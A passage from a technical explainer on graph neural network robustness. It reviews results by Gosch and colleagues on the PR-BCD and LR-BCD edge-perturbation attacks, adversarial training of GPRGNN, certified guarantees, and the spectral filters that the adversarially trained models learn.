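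They also limited how much the attacker could change around each node. A budget of 5% allows about 400 changes on Cora-ML, whose nodes mostly have fewer than three neighbours. (Gosch and colleagues give 798, apparently counting each edge in both directions.) With only this overall limit, an attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, so their new attack, LR-BCD, also limits the changes at each node to half its number of edges, rounded down. It can't add or delete edges at a node with a single neighbour, but it can still influence that node's prediction by changing edges elsewhere, such as those of its neighbour. Accuracies tend to be higher under LR-BCD than under PR-BCD, which has only the overall limit.

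They trained GPRGNN with one of the two attacks at a budget of 20% and tested it with the same attack at 25%. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | PR-BCD: GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, adversarial training | LR-BCD: GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 38.0 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 74.4 |
| Citeseer | 38.0 | 45.9 | 64.3 | 45.3 | 50.8 | 70.1 |
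| Pubmed | 39.3 | 42.7 | 68.8 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 30.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 6.9 | 15.3 | 28.9 | 15.8 | 28.4 | 33.8 |

These are adaptive attacks on the final models. Adversarial training improved robustness in every case, usually by a wide margin. On clean graphs, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was at least as accurate as the GCN on the three citation networks, but about 4 points less accurate on Squirrel.

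The adversarially trained models also used self-training, so the table doesn't show the effect of adversarial training alone. A further comparison on Citeseer separates the two. The numbers are percentage points gained over a normally trained GCN, under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%:

| Model | Normal training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
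| APPNP | 2.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| ChebNetII | 7.6 | 10.4 | 19.8 |
| GPRGNN | 7.9 | 19.6 | 26.3 |

ChebNetII is a newer version of ChebNet with one learned coefficient per order. GCN and APPNP, which have fixed filters, gained almost nothing from adversarial training once they used self-training. The two models with learnable filters gained 9.4 and 6.7 points.

APPNP and GPRGNN are especially useful to compare because, in these experiments, they share the same feature network, matrix S and ten propagation steps, and differ mainly in whether the coefficients are fixed or learned. The large gap between them is good evidence that the coefficients affect robustness. They may do so by changing which frequencies pass, or simply by giving a node's own features more weight, since APPNP fixes that weight at a low value.

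The benefits largely disappear on arXiv, a much larger citation network with about 170,000 nodes. All its training nodes have labels, so self-training isn't possible. GPRGNN's accuracy under a 10% LR-BCD attack was 53.5% after adversarial training with LR-BCD, compared with 52.3% after normal training. Under PR-BCD, the normally trained model reached 50.3%, while the two adversarially trained versions reached 48.4% and 44.4%.

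Gosch and colleagues also calculated guarantees that hold against any attack. They classified each node on 100,000 random versions of the graph and took the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a limited number of edge changes can't reverse it. On Citeseer, the share of nodes that were correctly classified and protected against any three added edges was 1.7% for a GCN, 44.1% for a normally trained GPRGNN and 70.7% for one adversarially trained with PR-BCD.

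These guarantees apply to the majority vote, not to the original model, and they favour models that rely little on edges. Each random version drops 60% of the edges and adds each missing edge with a probability of 1%. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, this gives a node about 20 random neighbours, far more than the genuine neighbours it keeps. A model scores highly only if it is accurate on such graphs.

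### Which filter the attacked model learns

The filter that GPRGNN learned depended on the attack used in training. After normal training, the filter was low-pass. Training with LR-BCD kept this general shape but made the filter pass more of the spectrum, while training with PR-BCD made it high-pass. Gosch and colleagues found the change to high-pass on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer.

The coefficients changed as well. With PR-BCD, the largest were γ₀ and γ₂, followed by γ₄, while those of the odd powers were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues interpret this as the model suppressing information from other nodes. On a small social network, the Karate Club graph, the trained model almost ignored the edges. It can't have done so on the citation networks, because the 25% attack, which changes edges, still lowered its accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 69.0%.

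The robust model still relies on low frequencies, though less exclusively, if the attacker can change only part of each neighbourhood. If the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods, the low-frequency signal may no longer help much in predicting a node's class, and the model learns to suppress it. These results therefore do not support the claim that low frequencies are always safer.

The evidence for even hops is weaker than the coefficients suggest. GPRGNN uses S, which includes self-loops, so its even powers also contain direct neighbours. If every node has four neighbours,

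S² = (I + 8Â + 16Â²)/25.

Unlike EvenNet, a model with only even powers of S therefore doesn't ignore odd hops. Gosch and colleagues explain the even coefficients by pointing out that a node's own features return to it after two steps. But in this example S and S² both return one fifth of a node's own value, so their explanation doesn't show why training suppressed the first power and kept the second.

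The PR-BCD filter may partly support the idea that middle frequencies are safer. If γ₀ is positive and the odd coefficients are zero, the response is smaller at λ = 1 than at λ = 0 only if the later coefficients sum to a negative number. For example, the filter 0.7 − 0.3λ² has a response of 0.4 at the lowest frequency (λ = 1), 0.7 at the middle (λ = 0) and 0.63 at λ = −1/2, which is near the highest frequency on citation networks with self-loops. This curve peaks in the middle, although it looks high-pass, and its coefficients have the same signs as those of Mid-GCN's original filter, I − Â². The LR-BCD filter gives this idea less support because it remains mostly low-pass.

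The results for the slope view are mixed. Gosch and colleagues point out that the LR-BCD filter satisfies the integral Lipschitz condition less well, contrary to the recommendation that follows from Gama and colleagues' stability theory. However, that theory does not cover crafted attacks, and a comparison of slopes also has to account for the weights in the feature network. The PR-BCD filter fits the slope view better, because giving more weight to γ₀ flattens the response relative to its overall size. At the extreme, a model that uses only γ₀ has zero slope and is fully protected against changed edges, but it gains nothing from the graph.
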